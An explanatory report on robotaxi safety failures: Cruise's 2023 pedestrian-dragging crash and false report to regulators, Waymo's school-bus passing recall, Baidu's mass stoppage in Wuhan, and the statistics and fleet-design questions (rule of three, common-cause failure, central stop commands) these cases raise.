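A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but the car was programmed to respond to this side impact by pulling over to the outermost lane. It was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not recognise that it was there and moved the car forward at up to 12 km/h. One camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software did not track them. The software finally stopped the car because a rear wheel was turning at a different speed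 from the others, which it treated as a fault in the car.

Exponent found no broken part or software malfunction that could have contributed. It concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and stayed stopped to investigate. The dragging lasted about seven seconds, leaving Cruise's remote staff very little time to step in. According to notes of an internal interview, one of them saw that the car "was already pulling over to the side".

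Pulling over after a crash is often sensible, because a stopped car in a traffic lane can cause another crash. But it is dangerous when the software has lost track of what the car hit. Cruise could have required its cars to stay put after any contact with a possible pedestrian until a person had checked the cameras. That would have prevented the dragging but left more cars blocking traffic.

### The recall and the end of Cruise's robotaxis

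Cruise recalled 950 units of its driving software in November 2023. A recall is a company's formal notice of a safety defect, and for a robotaxi fleet the fix is usually new software. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), a car with the new software would have stayed still after the impact. Cruise installed the new version first on test cars with human safety drivers.

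The recall covered software going back to October 2021, so cars had probably been driving with the error for a long time before a rare combination of events exposed it. Even after the crash, Cruise needed about three weeks to search old driving data and run simulations to judge whether it could happen again.

When many cars run the same software, one car's crash is evidence about all the others, so regulators need the facts quickly. By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees had been told that the car had dragged the woman. The employees who met regulators that day did not mention this. They tried to play a video that showed it, but poor internet connections interrupted the video. Cruise's written report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, also left out the dragging. California suspended Cruise's driverless permit on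 24 October, and two days later Cruise paused its driverless cars everywhere.

Quinn Emanuel's review, which Cruise paid for, found that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators. But in November 2024 Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record to influence its investigation, and agreed to pay $500,000, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. This admission is stronger evidence than the review, although companies also settle charges to avoid a trial. California's utilities commission also fined Cruise $112,500, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*.

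The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned, and Cruise dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff, as Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports. On 10 December 2024, GM (2024) announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxis. The crash probably contributed, but GM cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2025 because Cruise's driving software was no longer on public roads.

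### Waymo's cars and stopped school buses

American drivers have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing the road. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped but then drove on while the bus was still loading or unloading.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to a software update. The software already had a feature to keep cars from getting in the way of buses and other priority vehicles. The update, dated 20 August 2025, reached most of the fleet in mid-September and changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a waiting car as being in the school bus's way, and the older feature then made the car drive on.

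The first known case was on 22 September. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, while NHTSA was opening an investigation, and installed a fix on all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. Waymo filed the recall on 10 December. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions linked to the error, and says the sensors for detecting people kept working while the cars passed the buses. But the school district in Austin, Texas, described a car passing a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*.

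The violations continued after the fix. CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas* reports that the Austin district had recorded 19 by early December, including one on 1 December. The district's count had reached 23 by late January 2026, according to Education Week (2026). Schools in Atlanta had counted nine since May 2025. If any of those nine happened before the August release, that release can't have been the only cause.

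A violation in Austin on 12 January 2026 had a different cause. The NTSB, which investigates transport accidents, describes it in a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Its software queried a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human-driven vehicles also passed the bus.

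Fixing how the software handles priority vehicles could not have prevented the assistant's mistake. Waymo could reduce the risk by requiring a second person to confirm such an answer, or by keeping the car stopped until the bus leaves. Either would delay the car, but waiting an extra minute behind a school bus does little harm.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether the 2025 fix was adequate. Most of the incidents it identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

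Neither statement gives the rate of violations. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the fix, and NHTSA could count incidents over a much longer period afterwards. If there were ten violations in those two months and 15 in the next ten, for example, most would have come after the fix even though the monthly rate fell from 5 to 1.5. NHTSA has not published the total, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post based on the agency's filing. Waymo's roughly eight months without a citation include the summer holidays, and a car can break the rule without getting one. The later incidents do show that the November fix did not solve the whole problem.

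### How a rare failure becomes a daily one

An error that one car would hardly ever make can happen often in a large fleet. Suppose that a robot fails once per million operating hours on average, and that each robot runs for 10 hours a day:

| Robots in the fleet | Operating hours per day | Average time between failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100,000 days, or about 274 years |
| 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 days |
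| 3,000 | 30,000 | 33 days |
| 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 1 day |

The robots are equally reliable in every row. A company that runs 100 of them for a year will probably see no failures, and may reasonably think its product is safe. If it then builds 100,000 without changing anything, it should expect a failure every day.

Waymo finished installing the fix for its school bus error 56 days after the first known case. If its 3,067 cars each ran for 10 hours a day, the fleet drove for about 1.7 million hours in that time. It received twelve citations, or about one per 143,000 hours. At that rate, a single car would have run for about 39 years before its first. The true rate of violations was higher, because police don't see every one, but a few test cars could easily have missed the error.

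How much this matters depends on the harm each failure does. A company can tolerate one robot in a fleet of 100,000 stopping for no reason each day, as long as the others keep moving, but one failure per million hours would be far too many if each could kill a child.

### The rule of three

Statisticians have a simple way to estimate how much testing it takes to show that failures are rare. If a robot fails on average once per million hours, the chance that it gets through a test without failing falls as the test gets longer:

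| Length of the test | Chance of no failure |
|---|---|
| 1 million hours | 37% |
| 2 million hours | 14% |
| 3 million hours | 5% |

The formula behind the table is:

chance of no failure = e^(−failure rate × hours)

Here e is about 2.718. The chance drops to 5% when the failure rate times the hours reaches 3, or 2.996 to be exact, which gives the rule of three:

hours needed without a failure = 3 ÷ highest acceptable failure rate

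After three million hours without a failure, a company can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than one per million hours. A robot with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of running that long without failing. If one failure occurs during the test, the company needs about 4.7 million hours in total to make the same claim.

A fleet of 100 robots running 10 hours a day would need 3,000 days, or more than eight years, to collect three million hours. A fleet of 100,000 could do it in three days, but that would put 100,000 unproven robots among the public. If their true failure rate were ten times too high, they would be expected to fail about 30 times in those three days.

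Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied this reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Human drivers in the United States were then causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars were no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles (about 440 million kilometres) without a death. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would need about 12.5 years. Showing that the cars were somewhat safer than human drivers would take billions of miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies need other methods besides test driving to prove the cars are safe before putting them into service.

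Waymo now has thousands of cars, so it can cover such distances much faster than the fleet in that example. But the rule of three assumes that the failure rate stays constant and that the test resembles later use. For example, a million hours of driving during the school holidays provide almost no evidence of how a car behaves around school buses.

### Why new software needs new evidence

In this sense, an over-the-air update is an authorised reprogramming of the whole fleet. Waymo was entitled to install its August release, and no intruder was involved, but the release unintentionally changed the behaviour of about 3,000 cars.

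The update also weakened the earlier evidence. Millions of miles with the old software had tested the priority feature only with the old predictions, so they couldn't show what it would do with different ones.

This makes the rule of three hard to use in practice. The August release was in wide use for about two months before the fix replaced it. If each car drove 100 miles a day, the fleet covered about 18 million miles in that time, less than 7% of the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock's calculation requires. A company that updates its software every few months may never collect enough miles on one version to say much about its death rate.

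Evidence gathered before a software update can still be useful afterwards. If engineers change the colour of an icon on the passenger's screen and can show that the screen has no connection to the driving software, the old miles still count in full. A change to the prediction system calls for more new testing, even if it affects only a few lines of code or a small part of a trained model, because much of the car's planning depends on that system's output.

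Companies can get much of this evidence without driving millions of new miles. They can run the new software on recordings of past encounters with school buses and compare its choices with the old version's. They can also simulate rare events, such as a pedestrian landing in front of the car, and test with real buses on a closed track. These methods cover a known danger much better than road miles do, but they work only for situations somebody has thought to include.

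A gradual release limits the damage from errors the tests miss, but it can't be relied on to find rare ones. If Waymo had first installed the August software on 5% of its fleet for a week, those 153 cars would have driven about 10,700 hours. At the rate of one citation per 143,000 hours, the company would have had about a 7% chance of seeing a citation before it updated the remaining cars. Checking the cars' recordings for every violation would improve the odds of finding the error, and Waymo found its first known case through its own monitoring.

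Corrections are updates too, so they need the same testing. Waymo's November release stopped cars from giving way to the bus at the wrong moment, and it also made other changes to their behaviour around school buses. Each of these could have introduced a new error, and the company had to weigh that risk against the danger of leaving the known error in place for longer.

### Waymo's crash record compared with human drivers'

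The school bus violations should be weighed against evidence that Waymo's cars crash much less often than human drivers do. The most detailed peer-reviewed comparison is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025). It compares the crashes Waymo had to report to NHTSA with police data on human drivers in the same cities and on similar roads.

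Waymo's cars drove 56.7 million miles without anyone behind the wheel up to January 2025. Over those miles, they had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than the human benchmark, and 96% fewer crashes between vehicles at intersections that injured someone. Kusano and colleagues found no type of crash in which Waymo's cars did significantly worse. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports similar figures from Waymo itself at the time of the school bus recall, with 80% fewer injury crashes and 91% fewer crashes that caused serious injury.

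Insurance claims support the same conclusion. *Comparative Safety Performance of Autonomous- and Human Drivers* (2024), a study by Di Lillo and colleagues with the insurer Swiss Re, found no injury claims against Waymo in 3.8 million miles, compared with 1.11 per million miles for human drivers. Waymo's true rate was probably no higher than about 0.8 per million, by the rule of three, so even this small sample is fairly good evidence of a lower rate.

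Waymo employees took part in both studies, and the company supplied the mileage. Human drivers don't report every minor crash to the police, so Kusano and colleagues had to adjust for the missing ones. Their comparison is therefore less certain for minor injuries than for serious ones. Their results cover surface streets but not motorways. And 56.7 million miles is too short a distance to measure deaths well, because human drivers would cause fewer than one on average over that distance at the rate Kalra and Paddock used.

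Crash rates also average over many software versions and miss dangerous behaviour that doesn't end in a crash. The school bus error would not have appeared in them, because none of the violations Waymo linked to it led to a collision. The August release could have been worse than the one before it without much effect on the average. The studies are therefore strong evidence that Waymo's cars caused fewer injuries overall in the places and years covered, but weak evidence that any particular update is safe.

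Shared software also means that one correction can reach every car. Waymo installed its fix across the fleet in 13 days, and since it owns all the cars, it didn't have to wait for owners to act. Human drivers passed the school bus in Austin five times in one morning, and each of them has to be taught or fined separately. A shared correction helps most when the company finds the error early, reports it fully and checks that the correction worked.

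## The night Baidu's robotaxis stopped in Wuhan

On the evening of 31 March 2026, about 100 driverless taxis stopped on the roads of Wuhan, a large city in central China. They belonged to Apollo Go, a service run by the Chinese internet and AI company Baidu. Some passengers were stuck in the middle of fast traffic for nearly two hours, and other vehicles drove into some of the stopped cars. This failure stopped much of a fleet on the same evening, whereas the driving errors at Cruise and Waymo showed up in one car at a time.

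### Passengers on the ring road

At 8:57 p.m., police began receiving calls about Apollo Go cars that couldn't move, Zhang (2026) reports in *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption*. Some cars had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China’s Wuhan*. Passengers could open the doors from inside, but some thought it safer to stay in the car.

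One of them, a man named Lu, had lorries speeding past him on both sides. HK01's *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓？*, a Hong Kong news report, says the system kept cutting off his calls from the rear screen. At about 10 p.m., after nearly two hours, the car drove itself to the roadside. He stayed inside because he didn't know where he could walk. Police and an Apollo Go driver reached him at about 11. If his times are right, his car stopped soon after 8 p.m., well before the first call to the police.

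Lu also told Wang that the car left the main carriageway only after the emergency system responded (*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, 2026). The car could still drive, so its motors and sensors were probably working when it stopped.

The emergency button worked for some passengers. One saw an on-screen message saying to expect staff within about five minutes. He waited ten, pressed the button and reached a person in under 20 seconds, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) reports that another passenger pressed the button repeatedly, was cut off each time, and then needed more than 20 phone calls to get through. An overloaded call centre would produce this pattern, though a network fault might too.

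A woman named Zhou got a warning that her robotaxi had a problem and that she shouldn't open the door. The car drove on for more than ten minutes before it stopped on an elevated road. A passing traffic officer helped her leave, but she still had to pay the fare.

### How many cars and how many collisions?

Police mentioned only "multiple" cars in their statement. The Los Angeles Times attributes a figure of more than 100 to that statement, but a Reuters report in The Standard attributes "at least 100" to a traffic officer in a video from the Shanghai outlet The Paper. Other reports range from "dozens", in 星岛头条's *萝卜快跑故障后 传官方停发自动驾驶新牌照* (2026), to about 200, in Carscoops (2026). About 100 is the best available figure, but it rests mainly on one officer's account.

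Estimates of the size of Baidu's Wuhan fleet differ even more. 星岛头条 reports about 400 cars, while Singh, in *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch*, reports more than 1,000. So roughly a tenth to a quarter of the fleet stopped in traffic. The others may have been parked, or the fault may not have reached them.

There were almost certainly accidents, although CNN Portugal's *Deixaram passageiros retidos após imobilização repentina* (2026) reports that there were none. Wang describes videos of cars being hit from behind, and Smy (2026), in *China suspends robotaxi permits after mass outage*, cites a count of at least three collisions. Nobody reports any injuries.

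### Lost contact or a command from engineers?

The only official explanation is the preliminary one that police gave within hours, a "system failure". That rules out very little.

Many Chinese reports attribute the stoppage to a lost connection. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that a breakdown in communication between the cars and Baidu's central system was more likely than a fault in the driving software. An automated message in Lu's car also mentioned a "network issue". By July, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a column on a Chinese news portal, stated as fact, without naming a source, that the cars had lost contact with the cloud, which made them stop where they were.

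In a rival account, Baidu's engineers caused the stoppage. According to NOWnews' *中國百輛「蘿蔔快跑」癱瘓釀事故初步原因曝！傳北京停發牌照*, which relays reports by Nikkei Asia and Reuters, a preliminary inquiry found that the engineers had, without authorisation, ordered moving cars to stop where they were and collect data. Carscoops attributes the same claim to a single unnamed source.

The explanation involving the engineers' command has slightly better support, since the reports tie it to an investigation, but neither explanation is confirmed. Wuhan's transport bureau promised on 2 April to publish its findings, and NOWnews expected a final report by the end of May. There seems to be no published official finding. On 5 September, FintecDaily wrote that Baidu still hadn't disclosed the cause or what it had fixed.

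The two accounts require different fixes. If the cars stopped because they lost their connection, they need a better way to handle that. If a command stopped them, the connection was working, and Baidu needs tighter control over who can send such a command and to how many cars.

### A safe stop for one car

Engineers call a driverless car's safe state a minimal risk condition. For a single car, stopping is often reasonable. A stationary car can't run anyone over, its hazard lights warn other drivers, and most will steer round it. Driving on adds risk because a car that has lost contact can't get human help if it meets something its software can't handle.

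A car stopped at the roadside is much less likely to be hit than one stopped in a middle lane, and Zhu said Baidu's cars should ideally have pulled over. But pulling over takes longer and requires working sensors and a free space. It can also be the wrong response after a collision, as in the Cruise crash, but a car that has only lost its connection usually has time to find a safer place to stop.

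The risk grows when many cars stop. Suppose that each car in a live lane has a 3% chance of being hit before somebody moves it, which is roughly what three collisions among 100 cars would imply. One stopped car will probably be fine. With 100, the expected number of collisions is three, and if the risks are independent, the chance of at least one is:

1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

In practice each car's own risk also changes. Crews take longer to reach it when 99 others also need help, and traffic jams delay police and ambulances. But jams also slow the approaching traffic, which makes collisions less severe. *우한 로보택시 집단 정지 사태* (김, 2026) relays a general point from the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr that a stop that is correct for one car can create a new danger for a city when dozens of cars stop together.

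### Common-cause failure

Two faults are independent if one doesn't make the other more likely, like flat tyres on two cars in different streets. In a common-cause failure, a single fault makes many units fail together. Both can produce the same average number of breakdowns, as in this example of a fleet of 1,000 cars:

| | Independent faults | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| What fails | A part in one car | A server that every car needs |
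| Chance of failure per evening | 1 in 1,000 for each car | 1 in 1,000 for the server |
| Average number of cars stopped per evening | 1 | 1 |
| Most evenings | A few cars at most | None |
| Worst evening in about three years | Probably 5 or 6 cars | 1,000 cars |

The difference between the columns matters a great deal to a city, which can deal with six stopped taxis but not with a thousand. A company that measures only breakdowns per car would not see it.

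The example also shows why investigators could suspect a shared cause in Wuhan before they identified it. If the cars had failed independently, the probability of at least 100 stopping on the same evening would have more than 150 zeros after the decimal point.

Duplicating parts is the usual protection against independent faults. If a car has two radio links that fail independently and each is down 0.1% of the time, both will be down only 0.0001% of the time. But if both links lead to the same server and that server is down 0.1% of the time, the car will be out of contact at least that often. Separate servers can still fail together if they share a power supply or receive the same faulty update or mistaken command from an engineer.

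### Five hours to clear the roads

A company usually plans its road crews for the breakdowns it sees on an ordinary day. Suppose that an operator has ten crews, and each needs 30 minutes to reach a stopped car, help the passenger and move it:

time to clear the roads = cars × minutes per car ÷ crews

| Situation | Time until the last car is clear |
|---|---|
| 1 car | 30 minutes |
| 100 cars | 5 hours |
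| 100 cars, with 20 crews instead of 10 | 2.5 hours |
| 100 cars, with jams doubling the time per car | 10 hours |
| 100 cars, of which 80 move to safety by themselves | 1 hour |

In the five-hour case, the average wait is 2 hours 45 minutes. Crews could go to cars on fast roads first, which would reduce the danger without shortening the total time. Doubling the crews would mean paying people who have nothing to do on most nights, so having the cars clear the road themselves is probably better.

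According to Smy, the Wuhan outage lasted about two hours. That figure doesn't measure how fast Baidu's crews worked, because some passengers walked away, police helped others and at least one car moved without a crew's help.

### Waymo's cars in the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut switched off traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco, and many Waymo cars stopped in the streets. An industry insider quoted in HK01 called the stops the cars' minimal risk response. A few days later, Waymo published its own account, which better explains why the stops lasted so long.

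Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and the company said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. But the software sometimes sends a remote worker a request to confirm that the car should go. The power cut produced so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion.

An illustrative example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose that five remote workers support 100 cars, and each answer takes one minute. Normally each car needs help once an hour, so the workers have 100 minutes of work per hour and are idle most of the time. During a power cut, each car needs help after every five minutes of driving. The workers can give at most 300 answers an hour between them, or three per car. Each car then goes through a 20-minute cycle:

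5 minutes driving + 14 minutes waiting + 1 minute getting an answer

The cars would spend three quarters of their time standing still, even though every car and worker was doing what the company intended. Removing the wait would take about 17 workers, more than three times as many.

The power cut was outside Waymo's control. Analysts cited by NOWnews contrast it with the Wuhan stoppage, which they blame on poor management inside Baidu. The contrast is fair for the trigger, but the queue for human help was part of Waymo's design. The company said it had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution in its early days and was now adapting them to its larger fleet. It announced an update that would give the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively, and said it would improve its emergency procedures.

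This should reduce the number of requests in the next power cut. It may not help in a flood or an earthquake, when the same cars could send different requests. Fewer requests also give people fewer chances to catch the software's mistakes, though people make mistakes too, as when the remote assistant in Austin failed to identify a school bus. Remote workers also can't help a car that has lost its connection, which, according to most Chinese reports, is probably what happened in Wuhan.

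### The permit freeze

Baidu's customer service confirmed on 1 April that it had suspended the service throughout Wuhan, according to FintecDaily. Customer service had told Wang that operations had resumed, but the later reports of a suspension are consistent.

In April, national regulators met officials from cities with robotaxis and told local governments to review their own safety arrangements. NOWnews also describes a meeting with eight companies. On 29 April, Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that China had stopped issuing new licences for level 4 vehicles, which drive without needing a person to take over. The Straits Times carried the report as *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*.

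The freeze kept companies from adding robotaxis, starting new tests or entering new cities. Existing services could continue, and Baidu's competitors Pony.ai and WeRide said theirs were running normally. The freeze limited the number of cars exposed to any similar weakness without taking thousands off the road. The safety review was meant to show whether the cars already in service had the same weakness.

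That review ended in late June, and by 23 July some cities were gradually issuing permits again, according to CNN Portugal, which also cites Bloomberg. Baidu's cars returned to three of Wuhan's outer districts around the beginning of August. FintecDaily describes the restart as a cautious trial on simpler roads, away from the busy centre. In one district, users could order a car but waited a long time without getting one.

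Starting on quieter roads reduces the harm if the cars stop again. Without a published cause, however, outsiders can't judge whether a repeat has become less likely, and other operators can't check their own systems for the same mistake.

### China's draft standard for lost communication

A draft mandatory national standard for automated driving, completed on 16 June 2026, addresses part of the problem. According to a July column on 凤凰网, when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails, the car must respond reasonably using its own systems and can't leave the problem to a remote helper.

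If lost contact caused the Wuhan outage, this rule would address the right weakness. Its value depends on what counts as "reasonable". A maker might argue that stopping in a lane is reasonable because the car is no longer moving. Testers could settle this by cutting the connection while a car is on an elevated road and checking whether it reaches the roadside. They should also cut it for many cars at once, because a test of one car won't show whether a hundred would all head for the same lay-by.

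If engineers ordered the cars to stop, the rule would have made little difference, since neither communication nor remote assistance had failed.

### Who should be able to stop a fleet?

An operator has good reason to want a central stop command. If engineers find that their cars don't recognise a certain kind of barrier, they can take the whole fleet off the road before anyone gets hurt. Without that command, they would have to stop each car separately while the others kept driving with the fault.

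But a command that can stop every car can also be sent by mistake or misused by an intruder on the server. If cars are designed to stop whenever they lose contact with the server, a server failure can have the same effect. Designers can reduce these risks by changing what the command does. "Finish this trip and take no more passengers" is enough for most defects, and "pull over at the next safe place" is enough for many of the rest. Cars should stop immediately in the lane only when even another minute of driving would be too dangerous.

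The operator can also send the command in stages. If it stops 50 cars a minute in a fleet of 1,000, someone who notices a mistake after two and a half minutes can cancel the command when only 150 cars have been stopped. But a justified stop takes 19 minutes to reach the last group. That delay would be acceptable for a fault that causes rare traffic violations, but not for one that makes cars accelerate towards pedestrians. An operator therefore also needs a faster command, and could require two people to approve it.

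A car that loses contact with the server can keep driving on its own software for a short time, then pull over if the connection doesn't return. Allowing more time gives the operator longer to repair the server before any cars stop, but it also leaves each car without human help for longer. The right length depends on how well the car drives alone. If a company's cars can't safely reach the roadside without help, a better connection would hide that problem without fixing it.
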